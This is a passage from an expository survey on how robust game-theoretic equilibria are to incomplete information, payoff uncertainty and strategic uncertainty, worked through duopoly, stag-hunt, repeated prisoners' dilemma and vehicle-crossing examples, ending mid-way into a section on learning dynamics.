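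The proof extends to continuous actions. In *Strong robustness to incomplete information and the uniqueness of a correlated equilibrium*, Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel (2022) call an equilibrium strongly robust if *all* the equilibria of nearby games with incomplete information approach it, not just some. For compact convex action sets and payoffs that are continuous or have only certain kinds of jumps, they prove that an equilibrium is strongly robust exactly when it is the game's only correlated equilibrium. Uniqueness is necessary because private signals can reproduce any correlated equilibrium without changing the payoffs. (Hare, hare) is therefore robust but not strongly robust.

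Many continuous games meet this condition. Einy and colleagues credit Abraham Neyman (1997) with proving that it holds for games with a smooth, strictly concave potential, and Takashi Ui (2008) for strictly monotone games. They add contests in which players spend effort to win a prize, and some models of price competition.

When the game is strongly monotone with constant α, a short argument also shows how far the players can stray. Let x be the actions in any equilibrium of an ε-elaboration. A player who knows that their payoffs are normal can't gain on average by moving toward x*_i, so for such players the average of ⟨v_i(x), x*_i − x_i⟩ is at most zero. The others contribute at most εB in total, where B is the sum over players of the largest value this product can take. Strong monotonicity and the first-order condition at x* imply that ⟨v(x), x* − x⟩ is at least α‖x − x*‖². Taking averages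 gives

E‖x − x*‖² ≤ εB/α.

At ε = 0 the right side is zero, so x* is the only correlated equilibrium. In the capacity duopoly with K = 6, α is 1 and B is 96. If payoffs are normal 99.9% of the time, the average squared distance from (4, 4) is therefore at most 0.096.

The kind of doubt that undermines (stag, stag) has little effect in this duopoly. Suppose firm 2 has to shut down with probability ε, and the firms exchange messages as the hunters did. Each firm's best reply is 6 minus half its rival's expected output. If ε is very small and firm 1 hears nothing, it thinks there is about an even chance that firm 2 has shut down, and produces 5.07 units instead of 4. Firm 2 produces 3.71 if its first message goes unanswered, and firm 1 produces 4.08 if its reply to that message goes unanswered. Each further deviation from 4 is about a quarter of the one before. The effect shrinks because a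 firm changes its output by only half as much as its rival's expected output changes, whereas a hunter must switch completely or not at all.

With K = 3 or K = 4, a firm with normal payoffs produces at capacity whatever it expects its rival to do, so the chain never starts. The K = 4 and K = 6 equilibria are therefore strongly robust to incomplete information, though neither is strategically robust.

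A continuum of actions does not by itself make an equilibrium robust. If the hunters can choose any probability of hunting stag, the stag hunt is a concave continuous game, but (stag, stag) is still not robust. The game is not monotone, because each hunter's marginal payoff from stag rises with the other's probability of choosing it.

*Strict Robustness to Incomplete Information* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2025) examines stricter definitions of robustness for finite games, in which players know only that their payoffs are close to the original ones. Under these definitions, a unique correlated equilibrium is still robust, as is an equilibrium that meets a slightly stricter version of the p-dominance condition. Every equilibrium that is robust in this stricter sense is also essential.

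The analyst's own model may already involve uncertainty. In an example from Morris and Ui, two players want to choose the same action in one state and different actions in another. The states are equally likely and neither player observes the state, so every choice has an expected payoff of 1/2. In a nearby game with a chain of beliefs, the players choose the right combination of actions for the state almost every time, and their expected payoffs are close to 1, although neither player's information about the state is noticeably better than a coin toss. No equilibrium of the original game gives this outcome.

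### Repeated games

In a repeated game, such as a weekly hunt, players can punish a partner who deserts them. Chassang and Takahashi (2009), in *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games*, extend the definition of robustness to such games by allowing a small doubt about payoffs in each round, independent across rounds. They prove that an equilibrium of the repeated game is robust if and only if, after every history, the prescribed actions are robust in the one-shot game whose payoffs include the value of future play.

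Their main example is the repeated prisoners' dilemma. In each round, two players who both cooperate get 1 each, and two who both defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets b and the cooperator −c. Players multiply payoffs by δ for every round of delay. Under the "grim trigger" strategy, they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. The total payoffs from today on are:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
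|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1/(1 − δ), 1/(1 − δ) | −c, b |
| Defect | b, −c | 0, 0 |

If cooperation is an equilibrium, this is a stag hunt with cooperation as the stag. Leaving mutual cooperation costs 1/(1 − δ) − b, and leaving mutual defection costs c. Cooperation is risk-dominant if the first is larger, that is, if

δ/(1 − δ) > b − 1 + c.

When players are certain of the payoffs, the condition is only δ/(1 − δ) ≥ b − 1, and c doesn't matter because no player expects to cooperate alone. With b = 2 and c = 1, grim trigger is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2, but it is robust only if δ exceeds 2/3.

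Players can close this gap by punishing selectively. If one player defects, that player must cooperate while the other defects for a random number of rounds, after which both return to cooperation. If both defect at once, they defect forever. Suppose δ = 0.6 and each punishment continues for another round with probability 0.3. A player who cooperates against a defector loses 1 today but gains from the other's punishment in later rounds, for a total of 1.23, compared with 0 from defecting too. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting about 2.04. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does, so doubt about the other's action gives no reason to defect. Chassang and Takahashi show that when δ/(1 − δ) is greater than both b − 1 and c, strategies of this kind are robust to the doubts in their example, in which one player is occasionally tempted to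 defect and the other gets a noisy signal of it.

Uncertainty about payoffs can also reverse a prediction. If two partner firms become more dependent on each other, b may fall a little while c rises a lot. This makes cooperation easier under complete information but makes grim trigger less robust. Chassang and Takahashi prove a "folk theorem" that robust equilibria can support a wide range of outcomes if players are patient enough and public signals reveal enough about who deviated. The theorem also guarantees that robust equilibria exist, which is not always true in one-shot games.

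Players may also be unsure of each other's patience. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) shows that in every two-player stochastic game with finitely many states and actions, a single strategy profile is an approximate equilibrium for all sufficiently similar ways of discounting the future.

### Worst-case payoffs

All of these results assume that players assign probabilities to the payoffs and agree on where those probabilities started. Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006), in *Robust game theory*, need no probabilities. Each player knows only a set U of possible payoffs and chooses the action whose worst payoff over that set is highest. A profile x* is a worst-case equilibrium (they call it a "robust-optimization equilibrium") if, for every player i, x*_i maximizes

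w_i(x_i; x*_{−i}) = min over u in U of u_i(x_i; x*_{−i}).

An ex post equilibrium is a profile that is an equilibrium for every u in U. It is always a worst-case equilibrium, because if x*_i does at least as well as x_i under every u, its worst payoff is also at least as high. Ex post equilibria often don't exist, but Aghassi and Bertsimas prove that every finite game with a bounded set U has a worst-case equilibrium.

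In a continuous game, if each possible payoff is concave in the player's own action, then the smallest of them, w_i, is also concave. If U is also compact and payoffs vary continuously over it, then w_i is continuous and Debreu's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. *Robust games* (2017) gives an existence result for a broad class of payoffs and applies the theory to a Cournot duopoly.

In the capacity duopoly, suppose the 13 in the demand function could be anything between 13 − d and 13 + d. Low demand is the worst case at every output, so the worst-case equilibrium is the ordinary equilibrium for demand of 13 − d. With K = 6, each firm produces 4 − d/3 in this equilibrium, and there is no ex post equilibrium because the ordinary equilibrium changes with demand. With K = 3, (3, 3) is an ex post equilibrium for any d up to 3. More generally, a strategically robust equilibrium of a concave game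 is an ex post equilibrium for every set of payoffs within its margin.

If demand turns out to be 13 after all, each firm could have gained d²/4 by choosing differently. *Robust games* proves more generally that worst-case equilibria are approximate equilibria of the game without uncertainty. But caution can raise profits if both firms are cautious. With d = 3, they produce 3 units each and earn 18 each instead of 16, because caution restricts output as a capacity limit would. If only firm 1 is cautious, and firm 2 knows it, they produce 2 and 5 units and earn 10 and 25. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) studies the effect of the amount of uncertainty by scaling the set U from a single point to its full size.

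Unlike a smooth payoff, a worst-case payoff can have a sharp peak in the interior of the action space. Suppose a trader can buy or short up to one unit of an asset whose price will either rise or fall by 1. The worst-case payoff from a position x is −|x|, so the best choice is x = 0. This is still the best choice if the possible price changes are 1.5 and −0.5, or any other pair with opposite signs. When players maximize their worst-case payoffs, an interior equilibrium can therefore stay exactly the same despite small payoff errors.

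The equilibria depend heavily on the choice of U. If the hunters know that a successful stag hunt is worth between 3.5 and 4, (stag, stag) is still a worst-case equilibrium. No chain of beliefs arises, because the hunters share the same set and each knows how the other decides. But if U includes the possibility, however unlikely, that the stag escapes and they get nothing, neither will hunt stag.

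### Samples and Wasserstein balls

Players often have some data, so they know more than the set of possible payoffs but less than the distribution. A common approach is to consider all distributions close to the observed one. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. Lowering every demand reading by 1 takes 1 unit of work, as does lowering a hundredth of them by 100. A Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution within distance r of the observed one, so it allows extreme scenarios only if they are correspondingly unlikely.

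In a distributionally robust equilibrium, each player's action has the highest expected payoff under the worst distribution in their own ball. Suppose each firm in the duopoly has seen demand of 12 and 14 equally often. Profit rises by x_i for each unit of demand, so the worst distribution in a ball of radius r lowers average demand by r and profit by r·x_i. Caution therefore has the same effect as an extra unit cost of r. With K = 6 and radii r_1 and r_2, firm 1 produces 4 − 2r_1/3 + r_2/3, and with K = 3 both firms stay at capacity as long as neither radius exceeds 3. (Wen, Gao and Chen (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Equilibria over the Wasserstein Distance for Generalized Nash Game*, use such balls for uncertain shared constraints instead, a kind of error that strategic robustness leaves out.)

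These equilibria are usually harder to find, because each player has to search over infinitely many distributions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Pantazis et al., 2025) replaces the ball with a penalty. Each player i imagines an adversary who can move any sample ξ̂ to a worse value ξ, with a penalty of λ_i times the squared distance. A smaller λ_i means that the player trusts the data less and is more cautious. Players can choose different values and don't have to share their data. For suitable λ_i, the equilibrium is the same as in the original game with balls, but the players don't know these values in advance.

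With the penalty, the adversary's problem splits into one small problem per sample. In the duopoly, a firm producing x_i imagines each demand reading to be lower by x_i/(2λ_i), and its marginal profit becomes

12 − 2x_i − x_j − x_i/(2λ_i).

If λ = 1/2 for both firms and K = 6, they produce 3 units each and treat readings of 12 and 14 as 9 and 11. If only firm 1 is cautious, the outputs are 2.4 and 4.8.

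In general, let w_i(x) now be player i's payoff gradient in the worst scenario for each sample, averaged over the samples. Because the adversary's response is already optimal, its adjustment to a small change in x_i has no first-order effect on the payoff, so w_i is the gradient of the player's worst-case payoff. If payoffs are concave in each player's own action, the equilibria are exactly the profiles that satisfy the first-order condition with w in place of v. This condition is a variational inequality with finitely many unknowns.

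Wang and colleagues prove that if the game is strongly monotone with constant α for every value of the uncertain parameters, the worst-case game is too, provided that

α > √N · max_i L_iL′_i/(2λ_i).

Here L_i bounds how fast the player's marginal payoff changes with the uncertain parameter, and L′_i bounds how fast the parameter's effect on the payoff changes with the players' actions. In the duopoly, α, L_i and L′_i are all 1, so the condition requires λ to be more than about 0.71. The condition allows for the possibility that caution makes a game less stable. In the duopoly, however, the extra term in the marginal profit only makes the game more strongly monotone, so there is a unique equilibrium for any positive λ.

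Wang and colleagues also give a procedure for reaching the equilibrium. In each round, every player draws a sample, finds its worst nearby value to within an error of ε_i, and takes a step along their payoff gradient at that value. If all players use step size 1/√T for T rounds, the squared distance from equilibrium, averaged over the rounds, is at most a constant times 1/√T + Σ_i ε_i. This bound requires strong monotonicity and does not apply to the final round alone. Players who differ in caution can therefore learn the equilibrium, though each needs to observe the others' current actions.

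They tested the method on a Cournot game with five players who each had 6 to 20 samples, then evaluated the result on 3,000 samples from a shifted distribution. The players' total cost was lower when one player was much more cautious than the rest, and lower still when two were. Some of this improvement may have little to do with the shift in the data. In the duopoly with K = 6, making firm 1 cautious with λ = 1/2 raises total profit from 32 to about 34.6 even if the samples are perfectly accurate, because the firms produce less.

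## Equilibria when players are unsure what the others will do

A firm may know every payoff and still be wrong about what its rival will do. With K = 6, each firm in the duopoly produces 4 units because it expects the other to do the same. If the rival produces 6 instead, perhaps because it has misread the market or miscalculated, the firm's profit halves. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* that modelling every possible cause of such a deviation is rarely feasible. They propose that players protect themselves against any behaviour close to what they expect, whatever its cause.

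### A ball around the others' play

Each player has a radius r and considers a Wasserstein ball, as in the previous section, but centred on the other players' strategies instead of on data. The player then chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the worst distribution in the ball. A profile x* is an equilibrium if, for every player i,

x*_i maximizes min over σ in B_r(x*_{−i}) of E[u_i(x_i; σ)],

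where B_r(x*_{−i}) contains every probability distribution over the others' actions within distance r of x*_{−i}. Lanzetti and colleagues call this a "strategically robust equilibrium". Since Lotidis and colleagues use the same name for an equilibrium that stays put when payoffs change, we will call the new notion a worst-case equilibrium.

The definition is a fixed point, because the strategies depend on the balls and the balls are centred on the strategies. In the duopoly we can solve for it directly. Each extra unit from the rival costs firm i an amount x_i, so the worst distribution raises the rival's average output by r. Firm i's best choice is therefore (12 − x_j − r)/2, and if both firms have the same radius, each produces 4 − r/3. With K = 6:

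| Radius r | Output per firm | Rival output each firm guards against | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.67 | 17.11 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 17.78 |
| 3 or more | 3 | 6 | 18 |

At r = 0 the ball contains only the expected strategy, so the equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. From r = 3 on, each firm guards against a rival producing at full capacity, and producing 3 units is its security strategy, the choice with the best worst-case payoff over all the others' possible strategies. Increasing the radius from 0 to 3 thus moves the firms from Nash equilibrium to security strategies. At r = 1 each firm guards against 4.67 units but sees its rival produce 3.67. This doesn't contradict the firm's caution, because it never forecast 4.67.

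With K = 3 or K = 4, the rival is already at capacity and can't produce more, so both firms stay at capacity for every radius.

### The vehicle and the family

The main example in Lanzetti and colleagues' paper is a game between an autonomous vehicle and a family waiting to cross the road. Dörfler (2026), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, a set of slides on the same work, gives these payoffs, with the vehicle's first:

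| | Wait | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| Decelerate | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| Stop | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

There are three Nash equilibria. The players don't randomize in two of them, (maintain, wait) and (stop, cross). In the third, the vehicle decelerates with probability 11/20 and otherwise stops, and the family crosses with probability 9/14. The security strategies are (stop, wait), under which neither the vehicle nor the family moves.

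Lanzetti and colleagues set the distance between any two different actions to 1, so the radius is the amount of probability that might shift from the expected action to others. A vehicle that expects the family to wait guards against a probability r that it crosses. Its worst-case payoffs are

- maintain: 10 − 60r
- decelerate: 9 − 14r
- stop: 0.

The vehicle does best to maintain speed if r is below 1/46 (about 0.022), to decelerate if r is between 1/46 and 9/14 (about 0.643), and to stop if r is higher. The family gets −1 by waiting and −10 by crossing in front of a decelerating vehicle, so it waits. (Decelerate, wait) is therefore a worst-case equilibrium for r between 1/46 and 9/14. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the vehicle would gain 1 by maintaining speed if the family were certain to wait.

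The equilibrium (stop, cross) disappears at a smaller radius. The worst case for the family is that the vehicle maintains its speed, which lowers the payoff from crossing to 10 − 110r. This falls below −1 once r exceeds 1/10, and the mixed equilibrium disappears at the same radius. Between 1/10 and 9/14, (decelerate, wait) is the only worst-case equilibrium. Lanzetti and colleagues solved the game numerically and report thresholds of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.65, each the next hundredth above the exact value.

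Decelerating lowers the vehicle's payoff by 1 if the family waits. If the family crosses 3% of the time, the vehicle's average payoff is 8.58 from decelerating and 8.2 from maintaining speed. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would slow down too.

The thresholds depend on which mistakes the players consider small. Suppose the distance from "stop" to "maintain" is 2, and "decelerate" is at distance 1 from each. A given radius then allows half as much probability to shift from "stop" to "maintain", so (stop, cross) remains an equilibrium up to r = 0.2 instead of 0.1.

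### Existence and randomization

If players can randomize, a worst-case equilibrium exists under the usual conditions for a Nash equilibrium, which are that the action sets are finite, or that they are compact and payoffs are continuous. Against each distribution in the ball, a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so their worst-case payoff is concave in those probabilities. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that a small shift in the centre of a Wasserstein ball changes the ball only slightly, which makes the worst-case payoff continuous. A fixed-point theorem similar to Kakutani's then gives an equilibrium.

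The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one distribution differs from another, would not serve the purpose because it is infinite when the new distribution allows something that the reference rules out. So a ball around "the family certainly waits" would contain no distribution in which the family might cross.

Computing these equilibria in finite games is no harder, in the sense of complexity theory, than computing Nash equilibria. Lanzetti and colleagues show that the problem is in PPAD, a class whose hardest problems include finding an approximate Nash equilibrium. They could not adapt the standard proof because it relies on players who randomize in a Nash equilibrium being indifferent between the actions in the mix. Cautious players can strictly prefer to randomize. In matching pennies, if player 2 is expected to toss a fair coin and player 1 has radius r, player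 1 could lose an average of 2r by showing heads but would break even on average by tossing a coin, whatever player 2 does.

In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, the worst-case equilibria are the Nash equilibria, whatever the radius. Let v be the amount that player 1 can guarantee, so that player 2 can guarantee −v. In a worst-case equilibrium, each player's worst payoff over the ball is at least what they can guarantee, and so is their actual payoff. The actual payoffs add up to zero, so they must be v and −v, and each player's worst payoff must equal their actual one. Therefore no small change in player 2's strategy can lower player 1's payoff. Since that payoff is linear in player 2's probabilities, no large change can either, so player 2 is playing a best reply. By the same argument, so is player 1. Conversely, at a Nash equilibrium, player 1's strategy guarantees v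 and player 2's guarantees −v against any opposing strategy. No other strategy has a better worst case, because the ball contains the opponent's equilibrium strategy.

Outside zero-sum games, caution can change which player adjusts. When player 1 gets an extra 0.4 if both coins show heads, player 2 adjusts in the Nash equilibrium by showing heads with probability 0.45. If both players have a radius above 1/22, or about 0.045, player 1 shows heads with probability 0.45 and player 2 tosses a fair coin. Each player's payoff then doesn't depend on what the other does.

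### Caution as a penalty

A concave game has a worst-case equilibrium in which no player randomizes, though the equilibrium strategies still protect each player against opponents who do. As with uncertain payoffs, the worst-case payoffs are concave, so Debreu's theorem guarantees that this equilibrium exists.

In games with quadratic payoffs, Lanzetti and colleagues work out the worst case explicitly. If the action limits of the other players don't get in the way, the player's payoff becomes

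u_i(x) − r‖B_iᵀx_i‖,

where x_iᵀB_ix_{−i} is the part of the payoff in which the player's action interacts with the others'. The penalty is the radius times the player's exposure to what the others do. In the duopoly the interaction is −x_ix_j, so the penalty is r·x_i, the same as an extra unit cost of r. With N firms it would be r√(N − 1)·x_i, because the ball allows all the rivals to overproduce at once.

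Like other worst-case payoffs, this one can have a kink that holds an equilibrium in place in the interior of the action space. In the game between Betty and Sue, every point on the line u_1 = u_2 is a Nash equilibrium. If each has radius r, Betty's cost becomes

u_1²/2 − u_1u_2 + r|u_1|.

Betty's best reply is now closer to zero than Sue's action by r, or zero if Sue's action is within r of zero. Sue's best reply follows the same rule. Since each wants to be closer to zero than the other, the only equilibrium is (0, 0), however small r is. The equilibrium also stays at (0, 0) if Betty has an extra cost ε·u_1 with |ε| at most r. If actions were unbounded, this error would otherwise eliminate every equilibrium.

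### Does caution raise everyone's payoff?

Lanzetti and colleagues observe that caution often raises the payoffs of all the players, even when everyone behaves as expected, and call the effect "coordination via robustification". They tested it on a Cournot game with four firms, identical in some runs and different in others, that each sold in three markets and had a limit on total output. As the radius grew, the firms cut their output in every market to guard against overproduction by their rivals, and all four earned more than at the Nash equilibrium. They also added random errors to the rivals' outputs, with a standard deviation of 20% of the equilibrium quantity, and found that the profits were robust to these errors.

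In the duopoly, each firm's profit is 16 + 4r/3 − 2r²/9 as long as the capacity limit doesn't bind. Profit rises until r = 3, where the firms together produce what a monopolist would, and falls back to 16 at r = 6. With a capacity of K = 6, the firms stop cutting output at r = 3, where profit is highest. With K = 12, they keep cutting until r = 12, where each shuts down for fear that the other will flood the market.

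As with caution about demand, a firm gains from its rival's caution but not from its own, so a firm that cared only about its actual profit would prefer that only its rival be cautious.

Lanzetti and colleagues also tried three two-player games with finitely many actions.

In an inspection game, a worker gets 5 for working. Shirking pays 10 if the principal doesn't inspect and 0 otherwise. If the worker works, the principal gets 5 without inspecting and 0 with inspecting. If the worker shirks, the principal gets −10 without inspecting and −5 with inspecting.

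**Free riding.** Each player can pay 0.4 towards a good that is worth 1 to both if at least one of them pays.

**A road network.** Two travellers go from S to T through either A or B. With the travel times in Dörfler's slides, the roads S–A and B–T each take 5 per traveller using them, and S–B and A–T always take 9. A bridge between A and B takes no time. Without the bridge, two travellers who each choose a route by a coin toss take 16.5 on average. With the bridge, they can take longer, because they may both be drawn to the route S–A–B–T and then share the roads S–A and B–T. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic slower.

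We can solve all three games exactly. The table compares the mixed Nash equilibrium, or the slowest one in the road network, with worst-case equilibria at a moderate and a large radius.

| | Nash | Moderate radius | Large radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection: payoffs of worker and principal | 5, −2.5 | 5.63, 0.63 (r = 0.25) | 5, 0 (r above 0.5) |
| Free riding: payoff of each player | 0.6 | 0.64 (r = 0.2) | 0.6 (r above 0.4) |
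| Road network: travel time of each player | 18 | 16.5 (r = 0.6) | 18 (r above 0.8) |

In the road network, at r = 0.6 the travellers stop using the bridge, and at a large radius they both take the two slow roads. Moderate caution leaves both players better off than a mixed equilibrium in all three games, but two of the games also have Nash equilibria without randomization that do better. In one, a single player pays for the good, for payoffs of 0.6 and 1, and in the other, the travellers take separate routes, for a time of 14 each. A large radius replaces these equilibria with outcomes that are worse for at least one player and better for neither.

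*Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to large populations. Each player guards against errors in the population's total or average behaviour and ignores their own effect on it. The paper simulates 100 identical electric cars that each need 9 kWh between 5pm and 10am. In one version, the price was constant until 1am and proportional to the cars' average charging from 2am. Without caution, drivers moved charging to the later hours until the two prices were equal, and charged twice as much in those hours as would minimize the total cost. Caution made the crowded hours less attractive, and at r = 1.2 the total cost was the lowest possible.

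In a second version with realistic demand from other users, the incautious drivers charged when other demand was low, which levelled out total demand. Moderate caution weakened this levelling, and at r = 4 the drivers spread their charging almost evenly and the levelling disappeared. Feik and colleagues say that fully characterizing when caution helps everyone is still an open problem.

In a symmetric, strongly monotone game with two players and one-dimensional actions, suppose each payoff is linear in the other player's action. Then a little caution at a symmetric interior equilibrium raises both players' payoffs if an increase in one player's action lowers the other's marginal payoff, and reduces them if it raises the other's marginal payoff. In the duopoly, each firm produces less because it fears that its rival will produce more, and this helps the rival.

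Caution has the opposite effect when firms compete on price. Suppose two shops have no costs and set prices p_i between 0 and 3, and shop i sells 2 − p_i + p_j units. In the Nash equilibrium both charge 2 and earn 4. A cautious shop lowers its price to guard against its rival charging up to r less than expected. Both then charge 2 − r and earn 4 − 2r. At r = 1 they reach their security strategies, charging 1 and earning 2. Like the duopoly, this game is strongly monotone with α = 1.

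Caution can also lower payoffs in finite games. In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag gets a worst-case payoff of 4(1 − r) from doing the same. If r is above 1/4, (hare, hare) is the only equilibrium left, and both hunters get 3 instead of 4. In the game with the family, the vehicle's payoff at the equilibrium where the family waits falls from 10 to 9 and then to 0 as the radius grows, while the family's stays at −1.

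### Uncertainty that vanishes

A worst-case equilibrium can lie far from every Nash equilibrium, but a little uncertainty can also be used to choose among Nash equilibria. Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), in *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty*, assume that player i treats player j's action s_j as s_j + t·ε_ij, where ε_ij is random noise with a smooth distribution and t sets its size. A profile is a t-equilibrium if each player maximizes their average payoff given this belief. A profile is robust to strategic uncertainty if it is the limit of t-equilibria as t shrinks to zero for some choice of noise distributions, and strictly robust if this holds for every choice.

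When payoffs are continuous, every robust profile is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not robust. In one of Andersson and colleagues' examples, player 2 receives −s_2² and so always chooses 0, while player 1 receives −s_1²s_2². Every s_1 is a best reply to s_2 = 0, but if there is any chance that player 2 chooses another action, the only best reply is s_1 = 0. Only (0, 0) is therefore robust.

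In the game between Betty and Sue, this test is less selective than worst-case caution. Suppose their actions can be any real number. If each thinks the other's errors average zero, every point with u_1 = u_2 is still an equilibrium for every t, so all of them are robust. None is strictly robust, because there is no t-equilibrium if Betty thinks Sue tends to choose slightly more than planned.

The main application is Bertrand competition, in which firms compete on price. The firm with the lowest price must serve every customer, and firms that tie for the lowest price share the market. If marginal costs rise with output, a range of prices can be equilibria. Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), in *Price competition and robustness to strategic uncertainty*, give an example with two firms, linear demand and quadratic costs, in which both firms charging the same price is an equilibrium for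 any price from 0.091 to 0.231. Demand of 1 − p and a cost of 0.2q² for q units reproduce these numbers.

At a price of 0.2, each firm earns 0.048 from its half of the market. By undercutting slightly, it would serve everyone and earn only 0.032, because producing so much is expensive. But a firm that is unsure of its rival's exact price can't count on a tie. It will serve either the whole market or nobody, so its expected profit is

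m(p_i) × (the probability that the rival's price is higher),

where m(p) is the profit from serving the whole market alone. At 0.2, m is positive, so the firm gains by cutting its price slightly to improve its chance of winning the market. At 0.12, m is −0.049, so the firm gains by raising its price to avoid winning.

If both firms have the same uncertainty, setting the derivative of this expected profit to zero gives

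t·m′(p) = m(p)·h,

where h is a positive constant that depends on the noise. As t shrinks, m(p) must go to zero, which happens at p = 1/6, or about 0.167. Andersson and colleagues prove that the price with m(p) = 0 is strictly robust and that no other price is robust, for any number of firms.

They compare this prediction with laboratory experiments by Abbink and Brandts (2008), in which fixed groups of two, three or four firms set prices repeatedly. In groups of three and four, the most common market price was the lowest equilibrium price at which a firm would not lose money if it ended up serving everyone. Pairs of firms also often chose this price, but they often colluded on the monopoly price too.

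Andersson and colleagues also study a bargaining game in which two players each demand a share of a pie and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly the whole is a Nash equilibrium, but as the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the player who is less uncertain about the other gets the larger share.

### Doubt about one's own model

A player can also consider every possible behaviour by the others, not just those within a ball, and discount the less plausible ones. Formenti's (2026) master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, applies this idea to large populations whose members play repeatedly and see only part of what the others do. These players have a reference belief about their opponents but suspect that it is wrong. For each possible belief, they add to an action's expected payoff a penalty that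 grows with the belief's distance from the reference, and they value the action by the lowest of these sums. In a robust Nash equilibrium, every action that a player uses is optimal by this valuation when the reference belief matches what the others actually do.

If the penalty is θ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard result gives the value of an action as

−θ·log E[exp(−u/θ)],

where the average is over the reference belief. A small θ means that the player trusts the reference less. Suppose the others do not randomize. Any belief that gives positive probability to a different action then has an infinite penalty, so the player acts as if the reference were certain. A Nash equilibrium without randomization therefore survives for every θ. In the stag hunt, (stag, stag) survives however little the hunters trust their beliefs, whereas it stops being a worst-case equilibrium once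 the radius exceeds 1/4.

Mixed equilibria do change. A hunter is indifferent between stag and hare if the other hunts stag with probability

q = (1 − exp(−3/θ)) / (1 − exp(−4/θ)).

This is close to the usual 3/4 when θ is large, but 0.97 when θ = 1. The result also shows how a robust Nash equilibrium, in which every action in the mix must be optimal by itself, differs from Lanzetti and colleagues' notion, in which a mix can be better than each action in it.

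Formenti proves that robust Nash equilibria exist whenever the measure of distance is continuous. They are also self-confirming, meaning that nothing the players observe contradicts the beliefs that support their choices. More informative feedback makes fewer action profiles self-confirming, but greater aversion to uncertainty has no such consistent effect. If the players observe their own payoffs and the measure of distance meets a further consistency condition, robust Nash equilibrium reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium.

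### Errors in the state of a population

Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, study an analyst's report of how a population divides among finitely many strategies, when the reported shares may be slightly wrong. They call a reported state x a state-robust equilibrium if x remains a best reply at every state close enough to x. The payoff functions and x stay fixed, and only the state at which players evaluate their payoffs varies.

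In the Hawk-Dove game, pairs of individuals meet at random and compete for a prize worth V, and two Hawks fight at a cost of C > V. In the Nash equilibrium, a share V/C of the population plays Hawk, and both strategies have the same expected payoff. Dove is strictly better if the share of Hawks is slightly higher, and Hawk is strictly better if it is slightly lower, so the game has no state-robust equilibrium.

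Sun and Guo prove that a state in which a population uses several strategies can be state-robust only if those strategies have equal payoffs at all nearby states. When each payoff is a linear function of the shares plus a constant, the state-robust equilibria of almost all games are the strict equilibria in which nobody randomizes. Testing whether a state is state-robust in these games takes at most one linear program for each strategy in each population. If the state fails, the solution shows which strategy and which direction of error cause the failure.

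A state can be state-robust even if two strategies tie there. Suppose strategy 1 always has payoff 0, and the payoff of strategy 2 is minus the share of the population that uses it. If everyone uses strategy 1, both payoffs are 0. This state is state-robust because the share using strategy 2 can't be negative, so any error in the reported state makes strategy 2 worse. It isn't strategically robust, because a small bonus for strategy 2 would make some of the population switch to it. Similarly, the equilibrium of the K = 4 duopoly survives every error about the rival's output but not every error about demand.

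A strategy that is a best reply throughout a neighbourhood has the best worst case over any ball inside it, so in finite two-player games this kind of robustness implies a worst-case equilibrium for every small enough radius. The converse fails in rock-paper-scissors. With two players, playing each action a third of the time is a worst-case equilibrium for every radius, because it guarantees an average payoff of 0. The same mix is not state-robust in a population. If slightly more of the others play scissors and fewer play paper, rock is strictly better.

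## Learning that reaches corner equilibria despite noise

So far the firms in the duopoly could calculate their equilibrium. If they have to find it by trial and error from noisy sales figures, it is a good prediction only if their adjustments lead to it. Noise can keep players changing their actions forever, but at a strategically robust equilibrium it eventually stops affecting what they do.

### Follow the regularized leader

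Lotidis and colleagues study a family of learning rules known as "follow the regularized leader", or FTRL. In each period a player receives a signal v̂_t of their marginal payoff and adds it, weighted by a step size γ, to a running total, the score y. The score then determines the action:

y_{t+1} = y_t + γ·v̂_t and x_t = Q(y_t), where Q(y) is the x that maximizes ⟨y, x⟩ − h(x).

Without the penalty h, a firm would produce at capacity whenever its score was positive and produce nothing whenever it was negative. The penalty, or regularizer, is a strongly convex function that makes the response gradual. The map Q from scores to actions is called the mirror map. Three common penalties give the following rules for a firm that can produce between 0 and K.

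| Penalty | Output at score y | When output equals K |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean: x²/2 | y, cut off at 0 and K | once y reaches K |
| Entropy: x log x + (K − x) log(K − x) | K/(1 + e^(−y)) | never, only in the limit |
| Square root: −2√x − 2√(K − x) | roughly K − 1/y² for large y | never, only in the limit |

The entropy and square-root penalties are "steep", meaning their slope becomes infinite at the boundary, so no finite score puts a firm exactly on it. The Euclidean penalty is not steep, so scores of 3 and 300 can both put a firm exactly at capacity.

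### What the players observe

Lotidis and colleagues consider two kinds of feedback. With noisy gradients, players observe their true marginal payoff plus an error that averages zero and is rarely very large. With payoff-based feedback, players see only the payoff they received and estimate the marginal payoff by experimenting.

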